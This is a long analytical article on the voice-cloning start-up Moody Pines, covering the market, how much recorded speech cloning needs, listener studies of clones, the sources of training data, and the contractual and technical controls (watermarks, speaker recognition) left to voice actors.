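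ElevenLabs sells ownerless voices alongside clones of real people, while Podsiadło wants every voice to trace back to a real person. This difference in principle will matter less to buyers who don't need a real person's voice.

Neither company can stop a third company from cloning an actor's voice. PYMNTS cites a World Economic Forum estimate that cloning a voice now takes only 20 to 30 seconds of audio. Any advert an artist approves on Moody Pines's marketplace will contain about that much.

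### Can many specialists succeed?

Gola told XYZ that many specialised companies could do well beside leaders such as ElevenLabs. His fund has invested in one of them, so the claim needs outside support. The best comes from the American start-up Rime, whose first major funding round was only $5.5 million, according to Axios' *AI voice startup Rime raises $5.5M seed* (2025). By then, more than 20 large companies, including Domino's, were using its technology in over 100 million phone conversations a month. ElevenLabs' agents handled about 65 million a month in September 2026. The two counts may not be comparable, since a call to order a pizza could be very short. But Rime had clearly found a lot of work with very little money, using its own speech dataset, which covers accents from Boston to Texas.

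ElevenLabs' early history also supports Gola. The Sequoia interviewer recalled predictions that the big AI labs would outcompete the company. Staniszewski said it survived because few people were researching audio, speech models needed less computing power than text models, and his team stayed focused. ElevenLabs had about 15 researchers and research engineers at the time of the interview, so a small group can evidently beat much larger companies at speech. Unlike ElevenLabs, however, Moody Pines is entering a field that investors have already noticed.

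Several other start-ups have raised more than Rime. WaveForms AI, which works on voices that respond to emotion, raised $40 million at a $200 million valuation (SiliconANGLE, *WaveForms AI raises $40M in seed funding*, 2024). PlayAI, which Race Capital also backed, raised $21 million. Boson AI has raised $70 million and says its models cost a tenth as much as its competitors', according to Herrera's *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (2026). These sums show that investors agree with Gola, but their agreement is weaker evidence than Rime's customers. Moody Pines would also find it hard to compete on emotion or price alone, because better-funded companies are trying both.

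Two announcements from November 2026 count against him. On the 11th, ElevenLabs said that in the coming months it would help businesses fine-tune its voice models on their own data (Murphy, 2026, *ElevenLabs Summit NYC*). It already makes transcription models for particular industries. Moody Pines wants to build specialised voice models for defined uses, and customers may soon be able to get something similar from ElevenLabs, the market leader. On the 16th, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was buying Kotoba, a Japanese voice AI lab founded in 2023. Kotoba had what looks like an excellent niche, a language in which the right words depend heavily on who is listening, but it stayed independent for only about three years.

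A sale like Kotoba's can be a success for an investor, but selling Moody Pines to a large platform might be a failure for an artist who joined because of its rules, unless her contract binds the new owner. Gola's claim seems right for companies that have their own data and customers the leader serves less well, but these companies may not stay independent.

### What several dozen voices could offer

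Moody Pines can't compete on choice. ElevenLabs has more than 17,500 voices, and its rival Fish Audio advertises over two million. If someone just wants a voice that sounds about right, these catalogues will nearly always be better.

A small group of actors has more to offer as a source of training data. Staniszewski told Sequoia that high-quality audio is scarce and often lacks an accurate transcript. Recordings labelled with the speaker's emotion and non-verbal sounds hardly exist. ElevenLabs had to hire people to label recordings and get voice coaches to train them and check their work. Moody Pines could produce the labels along with the speech. If a director asks an actor to read a line as if she were hiding her anger, the instruction becomes the label, and nobody has to guess afterwards what she was feeling. If 40 actors each read the same 500 lines in ten ways, a lab would have 200,000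 labelled performances and could compare how different people express the same emotion. It would still need other recordings for breadth.

Moody Pines has competitors here too. Defined.ai, which licenses expressive speech that actors have already recorded, may be cheaper because it doesn't have to pay for studio time. But a buyer of old recordings can't ask for a line again in a different mood. Besimple AI collects speech to a customer's specification, and Liva AI and Voices also sell voice data to AI labs. Moody Pines's advantage over them would have to come from Podsiadło's knowledge of what a speech model needs, or from actors who will work with her and not with the others. Defined.ai asks only for non-exclusive rights, so an actor may be free to sell the same recordings to several of these companies.

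The corpus business is very attractive because Moody Pines can succeed at it without beating the large platforms. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have released new voice models in 2026, and Boson is trying to undercut them. Any of the four could be a customer. But a lab that buys a corpus gets better at making voices, including ones that compete with Moody Pines's own clones.

The most promising buyers for the clones are probably those who need more than a library voice but less than a celebrity. Suppose a carmaker wants a voice that no other carmaker can use for three years, and wants the actor to return to the studio when the clone gets a line wrong. A library voice is a poor fit if other subscribers can use it too, and a film star may cost too much. Moody Pines could sell the carmaker an exclusive licence and a working relationship with the actor. But the carmaker will want to hear several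 candidates in each of its languages before choosing, and several dozen voices might include only one or two in each.

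## How much recorded speech a good voice clone needs

Gola assumes that Moody Pines can make good voice clones from relatively few recordings and with more accurate emotion. The first claim is now easy to believe if we count only recordings of the actor herself, because several systems from 2026 can copy a voice from less than a minute of audio. But their developers first trained them on thousands or even millions of hours of other speech, and that much is hard to get for a company that rejects scraped recordings. The claim about emotion has much less support, and accurate emotion may be harder to achieve with few recordings.

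### From text to a waveform

A current text-to-speech system works in roughly four steps:

1. Software rewrites the text as the words a speaker would say, so that "£12.50" becomes "twelve pounds fifty".
2. The system takes in a representation of the speaker. This can be a short recording or a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a voice sounds.
3. A neural network uses the words and the speaker representation to predict the speech. Some systems predict a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Many newer ones predict audio tokens, code numbers that stand for short slices of sound.
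4. Another network, called a vocoder or decoder, turns the prediction into a waveform, the signal that a loudspeaker plays.

Some systems fail without the first step. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish system for telephone assistants and narration, which they tested on 96 sentences containing digits. When they skipped the rewriting, every sentence lost something important, such as an amount or a date. When they included it, 86 sentences kept all their important information.

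The third step is the hardest. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that can work with audio tokens. One version cuts speech into slices of 80 milliseconds and represents each slice with 16 tokens. The first token mostly captures what the person is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. The network predicts each slice from the text and the slices before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

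A developer can use one person's recordings at three points in this process. Training the whole network on that person alone takes hours of speech. Few-shot cloning trains a base model a little further on the recordings, and ElevenLabs sells a version of this as professional clones. Zero-shot cloning, which ElevenLabs sells as instant clones, leaves the network unchanged and uses a short sample of the person's voice in step 2.

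### What the scores measure

Researchers usually ask listeners to rate the naturalness of each clip from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the mean opinion score. In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of the same sentence, including an unlabeled real recording, and rate each from 0 to 100. Both methods can also measure similarity if listeners compare the clone with a real recording of the person. For intelligibility, developers often run the clone through speech recognition software and count the errors in the transcript.

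Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many developers rely on an automatic similarity score. Speaker-recognition software turns each recording into an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*, or *a·b / (|a||b|)*. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Different teams use different recognition software, so a 0.77 in one paper may indicate a closer match than a 0.81 in another.

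High similarity scores can also mislead. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model small enough to run on a phone. On a 100-point scale, its clones scored 81.2 for similarity to the sample, while other real recordings of the same people scored only 73.8. A clone can't sound more like a person than that person does, so the clones were probably matching features of that one sample, such as the room or the speaker's mood that day. The developers had also rewarded the model for doing well on this score during part of its training.

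Software can miss differences that people hear. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned 40 Mandarin speakers, half of them with heavy regional accents, from about 20 seconds of audio each, using ElevenLabs and two other systems. Listeners heard a bigger difference between clone and original for the accented speakers than for the standard ones. The automatic measures showed no such gap once the researchers allowed for how much each person's real recordings varied. The clones were also easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers, so the systems may have been smoothing the accents away. If so, an actor who gets work because of her accent would have a clone that lacks some of it.

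### Studies of data size from 2018 to 2023

In *Experiments with Training Corpora for Statistical Text-to-speech Systems*, Podsiadło and Ungureanu (2018) predicted that clean recordings with highly varied prosody would improve a voice, but that more data would stop helping after the first few hours. They built a small corpus with a deliberate mix of features and tested it against much larger ones. The small corpus produced speech of the same quality, particularly for voices that used WaveNet, a neural network that generates the waveform.

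This result helps a company that has to choose carefully which lines to pay for. But a few hours of speech is still hundreds of times longer than the samples zero-shot systems now use, and an actor would need several studio sessions to record it.

In the same year, Latorre, Lachowicz and colleagues at Amazon tested whether recordings of other people could make up for missing recordings of the target speaker. In *Effect of data reduction on seq-to-seq acoustic models for speech synthesis*, they trained one model on 5,000 utterances from each of seven speakers, and other models on 15,000 utterances from a single speaker. By their rule of thumb of about a thousand utterances an hour, that is 5 hours per speaker against 15. In a MUSHRA test, the seven-speaker model had a median score of 62, the single-speaker models 61.5, and real recordings 74.

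So each speaker needed only a third as much of her own speech, but the pooled model was trained on 35,000 utterances, more than twice as many as the models it was compared with. A person with enough recordings could still get a better result from a model trained only on her own speech. For the one speaker with 25,000 utterances, the single-speaker model scored 68 and the pooled one 66.

Pooling made a much larger difference to reliability. The models trained on 15,000 utterances from one person produced only 46% of test sentences without a fault, such as a skipped sound or a repeated phrase, compared with 94% for the pooled model. Latorre and colleagues left the faulty sentences out of the listening tests, so the naturalness scores understate how much pooling helped.

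They also tried giving the model only 1,250 utterances from the target speaker, a little over an hour of speech, along with 5,000 from each of the other six. The result sounded more natural than an older kind of system that joined snippets from more than ten times as many of the target speaker's recordings. The average similarity score fell from 73.1 with 5,000 utterances per speaker to 71.3, though a difference this small may be due to chance.

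Pooling recordings from several speakers may not help at all if the pool is small. *Training Multi-Speaker Neural Text-to-Speech Systems using Speaker-Imbalanced Speech Corpora* (2019) reports an experiment with ten Japanese women who had voice acting experience, each with between 735 and 8,750 training utterances. When the researchers pooled everything, the speakers with the least data gained the most, and those with the most data lost nothing. When they pooled only 735 utterances from each speaker, automatic measures showed no clear gain over training on one person.

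By 2023, a team at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany had reduced the recorded speech needed to train a single-speaker model to two hours. In *Low-Resource Text-to-Speech Using Specific Data and Noise Augmentation*, Lakshminarayana, Dittmar and colleagues started with 23.5 hours of one person's speech. A model trained on all of it had a mean opinion score of 3.97. When they trained on two hours chosen at random, the score fell to 1.21 and the speech was unintelligible.

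The team then picked the shortest sentences, so that the network learned from clips of similar length, which raised the score to 3.02. They also added copies of the recordings with background noise, labelled so that the network could leave the noise out of its own speech. With both changes, two hours scored 3.98, as good as the full set. When they added noisy copies to the two hours chosen at random, the score was only 2.17. The choice of recordings therefore mattered a great deal, as Podsiadło and Ungureanu had found.

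The results are less certain because all 14 listeners came from the team's own laboratory. Because the sentences were short, the network couldn't learn how a speaker's intonation develops over a long one. Less than two hours of recordings didn't produce usable speech. Even this single-speaker system used a vocoder that the team had already trained on other people's speech.

### Cloning in 2026

With a base model, a voice clone no longer needs at least two hours of recorded speech. Saygili and colleagues measured the similarity of zero-shot clones made from samples of different lengths. The automatic similarity score was 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With two minutes of audio, however, the system's speech was mostly wrong.

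For a closer match, they trained an adapter, a small add-on to the base model, on one to five minutes of a person's speech. Training took about two minutes and raised the average score for four speakers from 0.65 to 0.77. More audio didn't always help. For one speaker, an adapter trained on nearly ten minutes scored 0.68, while one trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. The researchers suspect that using recordings from a single session matters more than the amount of audio. Background noise in the sample also made the system skip up to half of the words.

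These results fit Gola's assumption well, but they are based on software scores. Saygili and colleagues had not run a test with many listeners, and one native speaker made the decisions that required listening.

The listener evidence is better for Bangla. In *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) adapted Resemble AI's base model, Chatterbox, and used it to clone voices that were not in the training data. In a test with 24 native speakers, the clones scored 4.56 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.76 for real recordings. The similarity scores were 4.51 and 4.79. The clones were made from 10-second samples, and cutting these to 5 seconds lowered similarity only to 4.47.

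Ahmed and colleagues used 520 hours of speech from 36 people to teach the model Bangla. They chose much of the script to cover rare combinations of sounds, similar to what Podsiadło and Ungureanu did in 2018. An earlier Bangla system used about seven times as much audio for comparable similarity, although the two teams measured similarity differently.

Qwen3-TTS needs only 3 seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice. Hu and colleagues trained it on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. On a standard English test, speech recognition software got 1.24% of the words in its cloned speech wrong. In all ten languages, its clones also scored higher for similarity to the original voice than those made by Multilingual v2, an old ElevenLabs model.

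Clark and colleagues compared ZONOS3-Mini with ElevenLabs' current model, Eleven v4. On clean recordings in four languages, the two scored almost the same on similarity, 83.1 for ZONOS3-Mini and 82.9 for Eleven v4. Eleven v4 made slightly fewer word errors, 2.07% against 2.55%. But anyone can download ZONOS3-Mini for free and run it on a phone, so cloning a voice from a few recordings can hardly set Moody Pines apart.

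Long speech is still a weakness of many systems. BanglaBox can generate only about 34 seconds at a time, and long paragraphs tend to drift or stop early unless the text is split. Alania-2 works in chunks of at most 140 characters. When its developers tried to link the chunks by conditioning each on the end of the previous one, the voice drifted from the original. Hu and colleagues' version of Qwen3-TTS did much better, reading English texts of up to 2,000 words with fewer than 2% of the words wrong. But they had trained the model further on the voice it used, so the result doesn't show that a voice cloned from 3 seconds of speech could narrate an audiobook. Word errors also don't measure whether a narrator can hold a listener's attention for ten minutes.

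### Why emotion may need more recordings

Emotion is less settled. Clark and colleagues found a way to make ZONOS3-Mini's delivery happier or louder, among other changes, even on a single word. Their three default voices passed automatic checks for most of these settings. Accents were harder. At full strength, add-ons for 14 accents raised the share of clips in which software recognised the intended accent from 13% to 39%, but word errors also rose, from under 4% to over 14%. Alania-2 cannot produce whispered or slow speech.

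Even when such controls work, they produce a general kind of happiness, and the actor may express hers differently. If she supplies 20 seconds of calm reading, the recording won't show how she laughs or how she sounds when she is trying not to cry, so the system has to rely on other speakers for those. In 2018, listeners' comments led Latorre and colleagues to suspect something similar, that mixing speakers made the delivery more generic, though they thought people might even prefer the generic delivery.

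The two parts of Gola's assumption conflict here, because the fewer recordings an actor provides, the more of the delivery has to come from the base model. A clone that gets the actor's emotions right probably needs recordings in many moods, like those Andy Magee made for Replica, and those take hours. Moody Pines could still do well, because its actors are willing to come to a studio and Podsiadło has experience in choosing what to record. "Relatively small" might then mean two or three well-planned hours, a less impressive but more believable claim than 3 seconds.

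### Whether listeners can tell

Podsiadło distinguishes between sounding like a human and being the voice of a human. The two need separate tests, because a clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the first kind. The researchers used ElevenLabs to make instant clones of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. In the final experiment, 50 listeners heard the clones mixed with recordings of the real people and with 40 synthetic voices that copied nobody in particular. The listeners judged 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and only 39% of the other synthetic voices to be human. At those rates, someone trying to tell clones from real people would have been right about half the time, no better than guessing.

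Listeners did better in earlier research. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that many studies put their accuracy between 60% and 80%. Lavan and colleagues also made the task hard by using one sentence per voice and speakers the listeners didn't know, removing breaths, and replacing clips that had obvious faults. But they collected their data in October 2024, and clones have improved since.

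*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran the second kind of test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They answered "same" 59% of the time when one clip was a real recording and the other a clone of the same person, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person from different occasions and 26% for two different people. The clones thus came about three quarters of the way from sounding like someone else to sounding like the real person. Most listeners didn't recognise the speakers, so an actor's regular clients might be stricter.

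*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports higher figures from a similar test. The typical participant matched a clone to its owner in 83% of trials, and matched two real clips of the same person every time. In both studies, clones were close to the real voice but measurably worse. Moody Pines would need to close this gap to justify its claims, and a test like Tang and Groh's would show whether it had done so.

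### Whose speech trains the base model

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from 3 seconds of audio, but it was trained on more than five million hours of speech. ZONOS3-Mini's developers used 6.1 million hours from public and private sources. Some systems use less. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes OmniVoice, which was trained on 581,000 hours of open data. According to *PilotTTS* (2026), the PilotTTS model competes with the leading systems after training on about 200,000 hours. Its developers partly credit careful data filtering.

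All these figures are far beyond what Moody Pines could have recorded by June 2026. BanglaBox's studio speakers recorded about 28 hours each. If 50 actors each did the same for Moody Pines, it would have 1,400 hours, less than 1% of what PilotTTS used. At that rate, 200,000 hours would take about 7,000 actors. XYZ has not reported how the company deals with this, but there seem to be three main options.

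**Licensing enough speech** is the option most faithful to Podsiadło's principles, and it may be more practical than it appears from the figures. A model has to learn from a huge number of speakers to copy any stranger from a few seconds of audio, but Moody Pines mainly needs to copy actors it already works with. Fifty actors with 5 hours each would give it 250 hours, about seven times as much as Amazon's pooled model had in 2018. A model trained on this could probably speak clearly in all 50 voices, but Amazon's model sounded much less natural than real recordings. Newer designs should do better, though it is unclear by how much with so little data. The model would also be limited to the languages and styles the actors had recorded, and each new actor would have to provide hours of speech.

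The company could add licensed recordings from data suppliers, but it would have to check what the speakers had agreed to and pay for audio that its larger rivals may have got for free.

**Use open corpora.** Podsiadło told XYZ that Moody Pines doesn't use open audio libraries, so she has apparently ruled this out. A blanket refusal may be stricter than her reasons require, because open corpora differ widely in what their speakers and licences allow:

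- Emilia consists of audio that was already public online, and its licence permits only non-commercial research, according to *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026). The same developers also used LibriHeavy, which comes from public domain recordings on LibriVox, a site where volunteers read books aloud.
- Mozilla's Common Voice consists of clips that people donated. *OSynth* (2026), which uses it for simulated meetings, notes that the recordings are free for any use but that users must not try to identify the speakers.
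- The Bible readings in *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) have a licence that allows reuse if the results carry the same licence, which a company might not want for its own model.
- *BanglaKontho* (2026) offers 20 hours from a narrator who consented to the release. The rights holder agreed too, but only to non-commercial use.

Emilia seems to be the kind of source Podsiadło objects to, and a company couldn't use it commercially. Common Voice is harder to object to, because its contributors chose to give their recordings away. LibriVox is in between, because its volunteers gave up their rights, but someone who read a novel aloud in 2010 was probably not thinking about voice models. None of these people gets paid, and payment is part of what Moody Pines promises.

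Adapting another company's model would be by far the quickest route. BanglaBox shows that a small team can take a free base model and get close to natural speech in a new language. Chatterbox and Qwen3-TTS are both licensed for commercial use, but a software licence doesn't show that the people whose speech trained the model consented. Hu and colleagues give the amount of speech they used and the number of languages, but not where the speech came from.

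Synthetic training data still depends on recordings of real people. Saygili and colleagues trained Alania-2 on 18,195 hours of speech, 90% of which was generated by another model, VoxCPM2. Most of the rest came from real people on YouTube. The researchers designed the synthetic voices from text descriptions, so these voices belong to nobody. But VoxCPM2 had to learn to speak from real speakers, and Alania-2 picked up its intonation and some of its faults. A company that did this could truthfully say that it had trained mostly on voices with no owner, even though the model that generated them had learned from real people.

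In a cleaner version of the third option, Moody Pines would license a base model like the one Cissy Jones and Larissa Gallagher's company is training without scraped recordings, or the one Voice-Swap already has. The model would have to be good enough at speech, and its owner would have to be willing to supply a competitor.

A company limited by the size of its team would probably start by adapting a free model and replace it with a licensed one later. This is a guess, but the plan would be reasonable if the company told its actors and customers about it. But the replacement might sound worse. Trained on millions of hours of speech, ZONOS3-Mini and Qwen3-TTS have set a high standard, and customers used to it might not accept lower quality for the sake of speakers they will never hear.

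## What control an artist keeps after handing over recordings

The continuing control that Moody Pines promises performers, as XYZ describes it, combines at least five powers, and an actor can have some of them without the others:

- to approve or refuse each use;
- to limit the purpose and the duration;
- to see where customers use the voice;
- to get paid for the use;
- to withdraw the voice.

Each power can depend on technology or on a contract. Take the actor's power to approve. The company's software can block the release of any audio until she agrees. With a contract, the customer already has the audio and has promised to ask her first, so she can't act on a broken promise until she notices it.

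### One voice, three arrangements

Suppose an actor licenses her voice to a navigation app for two years and wants it withdrawn when the license ends. Her contract and the law determine whether she could withdraw it earlier. How fully she can withdraw it depends on what has left Moody Pines.

The company could keep her clone on its own servers, so that the app sends text and gets audio back. It could deliver the voice model to the app's maker, which would run it without the company. Or it could sell her recordings as part of a corpus to an AI lab, whose base model would then supply the app's voice.

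| Power | Clone on Moody Pines' servers | Model delivered to the customer | Recordings in a lab's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each use | Technology: no approval, no audio | Contract only | She approves the training once |
| Limit purpose and duration | Technology and contract | Contract, plus an expiry date if the software has one | Contract only |
| See where customers use the voice | The company's own logs | Whatever the customer reports | Whatever the lab reports |
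| Get paid | By use, from the logs | Flat fee, or the customer's count | Flat fee, or a share of revenue |
| Withdraw | The company switches the clone off | The customer has to delete every copy | The lab can delete the recordings, but the model has learned from them |

### A clone on the company's servers

With a hosted clone, Moody Pines would handle every new sentence the app needs. It could count the sentences to calculate her royalties, reject any that fall outside the licence, and switch off the clone on the licence's last day. As with an in-car assistant, she would approve the app as a whole rather than each sentence.

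Actors can have more say over shorter jobs. Voice123 lets clients hear their script in an actor's synthetic voice, but they can download the audio only after the actor accepts the terms and payment. The actor can negotiate or decline, and the support team will delete the voice at the actor's request. Podsiadło plans a similar system for her marketplace, although Voice123 clients don't need the actor's approval just to listen.

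Narrativ, a platform where performers license voice replicas for audio adverts, has a similar arrangement. SAG-AFTRA tells its members that they will oversee every use of their replica in an advert and be paid for each one. The brand has to identify the product in its offer. SAG-AFTRA's addendum for Narrativ (2024) also bars new uses during a strike under its audio commercials contract and requires all copies of a replica to be deleted. A platform that hosts every clone could stop new uses almost at once.

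But the technology belongs to the platform, so the actor would have to rely on Moody Pines's promise to switch off the voice.

Switching off the clone also doesn't delete audio the app has already saved. Navigation apps play "turn left" constantly, so a developer who pays by the sentence will probably store a recording of that phrase. Whether the developer must delete stored recordings depends on the contract.

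### A model delivered to the customer

Drivers lose their signal in tunnels and mountains, so the app's maker may insist on a model that runs on the phone. Moody Pines would then no longer see what the clone says. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, make the general point that safeguards on a server stop being reliable when the developer distributes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Even if the app's maker never published the weights, it would still be putting copies of them on many phones.

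When the licence ends, the maker has to remove the voice from the next version, but drivers who never update will keep hearing it. Moody Pines could build an expiry date into the software, which would give the actor some technical control over how long her voice is used but no record of what the clone had said in the meantime.

The artist's other controls depend on the wording of the contract. One SAG-AFTRA agreement requires producers to stop using a voice replica when the maximum period of use expires and, by default, to delete all copies. They must also take reasonable steps against theft. If they learn of an unauthorised use, they must try to take the material down and inform the performer. These are good terms, but the performer hears of a leak only if the producer notices it.

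### Recordings sold to a lab

If the app's voice comes from a lab's base model, it may sound nothing like the actor. Once she has agreed to the training, she has no separate uses to approve, because everyone whose recordings trained the model has a small influence on anything it says.

An artist who withdraws might want the lab to delete her recordings and to make its model unable to copy her voice. Deleting the recordings is easy, but it barely helps with the second goal. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-shot cloning model that was trained on 50,000 hours of English speech, then retrained from scratch without 10 of the speakers. The average similarity between those 10 people and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model had learned to copy voices it wasn't trained on.

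A lab can copy the actor's voice almost as well without her recordings as with them, so corpus work looks less risky for her. But for the same reason, taking the recordings back gives her very little protection from imitation.

### The tension between the two businesses

Moody Pines can most easily keep its promise of control for hosted clones, but it had not yet deployed its own voice tools in June 2026. The promise is hardest to keep for corpora, which would probably earn money sooner. An actor who has read about "full control" and then signs a corpus licence might expect more control than anyone can give her.

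There is a good reply to this. A data licence can restrict the lab to one purpose, forbid it to clone the speaker and allow audits, and a large lab has a lot to lose if it breaks the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) shows what such a licence can contain. Ethovox is Cissy Jones's company. These are the terms that bear on control:

- Ethovox may use the recordings only to build its base model. Any other use requires separate bargaining with the union.
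- The agreement defines the base model as one without any individual's recognisable characteristics, so a clone would fall outside the licence.
- The performer consents for as long as Ethovox uses the model.
- If Ethovox sells the model, that consent lapses until the buyer has signed up to the same terms and the union has accepted the buyer.
- Performers share at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from the model, in proportion to their hours of audio in it.
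- The union can inspect Ethovox's unredacted books on these payments.

Artists can still be paid reliably after handing over their recordings. The calculation needs only the revenue and each performer's hours, so nobody has to trace a voice through the model. The clause about a sale is also strong, because it directly addresses the risk that a buyer will ignore the old promises.

A union and a company run by a voice actor drew up this agreement, but even it does not let artists withdraw their consent, which lasts as long as the model. The drafters may have had little choice, since a base model would be hard to sell if any contributor could later demand its removal. A lab with more bargaining power is unlikely to offer artists better terms.

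The audit clause is also narrow, letting the union check only whether Ethovox has paid the performers what it owes them. An auditor would need to see a lab's training data and other models to find out whether it had used the recordings for a second model or to clone someone. Moody Pines could ask for that access, but a lab may well refuse. The Ethovox agreement was due to expire in October 2025 unless the two sides extended it, so it is better evidence of what a union wants than of what large labs will sign.

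Actors' experience with contracts gives some reason to doubt how much control artists will keep. Zhou and Hossain list ineffective "no-AI" clauses and a lack of any tracking among the problems voice actors face. The original male voice actor for a big technology company's assistant told them that he had done a single session and received a yearly non-compete fee, and that his voice was then widely used without authorisation. He regretted not having a lawyer look at the contract. An actor can sue over a broken contract, but only after finding out about the breach. Contract law was among the issues in Lehrman and Sage's case against Lovo, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

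A data licence can protect an artist's pay, and it can limit how a lab uses her recordings to the extent that the lab is honest or an auditor can check. It can't do much to let her withdraw them later. Moody Pines could deal with this by asking each actor for separate permissions to train on her recordings and to use her likeness. Voice-Swap already separates these rights in slides for the UN's intellectual property agency. An actor could then keep close control of her clone while selling recordings to a lab, knowing that she can't change her mind about the sale.

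### A template for voice-cloning contracts

BeyondWords, a company that makes synthetic voices, has published a free contract template for actors and the companies that clone their voices. It developed the template with lawyers, voice actors and the Open Voice Network, a non-profit that develops ethical standards for voice technology. BeyondWords' *We're helping AI voice actors get a better deal* lists the terms the template covers, most of which are relevant to the navigation example.

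At Moody Pines, the most important contract term would be the one covering how the company can use the recordings, because a single day in the studio could supply both a voice clone and a training corpus. The actor would want the contract to name the clone as the permitted use and rule out any other training.

The template also specifies who can use the clone, which here would be only the app's maker. BeyondWords applies a looser version to its own actors, letting any subscriber that meets their terms use their clones.

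The types of audio limit the purposes for which a voice can be used. According to BeyondWords' *US voice actors, AI voice licensing just got safer*, actors in the American version can choose the sectors in which clients may use their clones. The navigation actor could allow transport and exclude politics. But a list of sectors doesn't by itself let her turn down a particular client, so it gives her less control than Podsiadło's accept-or-reject button would.

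The template deals with what happens when the contract ends. For a navigation app, those terms would have to cover stored phrases and phones that haven't updated, as well as the voice clone. Otherwise, drivers could keep hearing the artist's voice for years.

BeyondWords also encourages a one-off fee plus payment by use, and has paid some of its actors by the character. Payment by use works well for a hosted clone. With a delivered model, only the customer knows how many characters the clone has spoken, so the actor needs a right to check the count. Reports and audits are not on BeyondWords' list, and an actor who starts from the template should make sure her contract includes them. BeyondWords recommends that both sides get independent legal advice.

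Other templates are for ordinary recording jobs in which the actor wants no cloning. The National Association of Voice Actors' *AI Rider* (2026), which is attached to a normal contract, bars the client from using the files for synthetic speech or AI training without the actor's knowledge and consent. It also calls for encryption or similar protection of any files the client stores in the cloud. The Australian Association of Voice Actors' *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025) overrides any conflicting arrangement, which helps when a client's standard contract claims very broad rights. An agreement like this might have spared Bev Standing her dispute with TikTok, if her client had signed it and passed on its limits.

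### Audio watermarks

Enforcing a contract depends on someone noticing a breach, so it would help if the speech itself carried evidence of its origin. An audio watermark is a signal that a developer adds to generated speech, which people shouldn't hear but detection software can find. If Moody Pines watermarked all of the navigation clone's speech, it could test years later whether the audio in a suspicious advert came from its own system.

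Routine steps in storing or sending audio can remove a watermark. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) write in *CRAW* that existing watermarks fail after noise removal and after compression by neural codecs, programs that encode speech compactly and then rebuild it. The watermark they propose holds up better.

Developers can train a watermark to survive codecs by applying one during training, but Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that the choice of codec strongly affects how well the watermark survives others. Training with two of the codecs gave promising results against codecs not used in training. *NeuMark* (2026) reports a trade-off in its own method between making the watermark survive and keeping the speech close to the original. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence, though failing to find one proves very little.

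Once a model is delivered to a customer, its watermark has to work without the customer's cooperation. *P2Mark* (2025) describes a way to build the watermark into the model's parameters, so that the speech is marked no matter who runs the model. The method was about as robust as two leading systems, but all three did badly after some simple changes to the audio.

If a stranger recorded the app and used other software to clone the voice, the clone would carry no Moody Pines watermark. Someone would have to recognise the voice to find the clone.

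### Using speaker recognition to find copies

Speaker-recognition software could search for copies by comparing a suspicious recording with the embeddings of every actor in a catalogue. It would flag any actor whose similarity to the recording passes a threshold. Voice123 does something like this for audio that lacks its digital signature.

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested whether software can identify the actor behind a cloned voice. Kato used about 63 hours of recordings from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and cloned 120 of their voices with several systems. Standard software trained on English speech missed 32% of the clones made with Seed-VC and attributed 19% to the wrong actor. Software trained on Japanese voice actors missed 18% and attributed 1.5% to the wrong actor.

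Voice actors are unusually hard to tell apart in this way because their trained voices are similar and each actor can sound like several people. Kato cites an earlier test of ten female voice actors in which the error rate was 2.6% when they kept to one style and 25.1% when they changed styles.

The results were worse for clones of people outside the catalogue. The standard software matched 54% of the Seed-VC clones to an unrelated actor, and the specialised software matched 14%. Real recordings of the same people were falsely matched about as often, mostly because some people sound alike. Even voices that Kato had designed from written descriptions, without copying a real person, matched an actor 12% to 17% of the time, much as the voice in the JFC advert resembled Jarosław Łukomski's.

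A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but misses more copies. At a strict setting, the specialised software wrongly flagged almost nobody and still found 57% of the Seed-VC clones, while the standard software found only 14%. Kato concludes that the method can support detection but shouldn't trigger enforcement by itself, and he recommends that a person review the matches. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) warns more generally that anyone who hears a familiar voice in a recording must now consider whether it is synthetic, as well as whether it belongs to the same speaker or a different one.

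Moody Pines has an advantage because false matches increase with the number of actors in a catalogue, and it has several dozen rather than a thousand. It would also know its actors' different styles from recording them. But the software can check only audio that someone has collected, and nobody routinely collects audio from inside private cars.

### Making a model unable to copy one speaker

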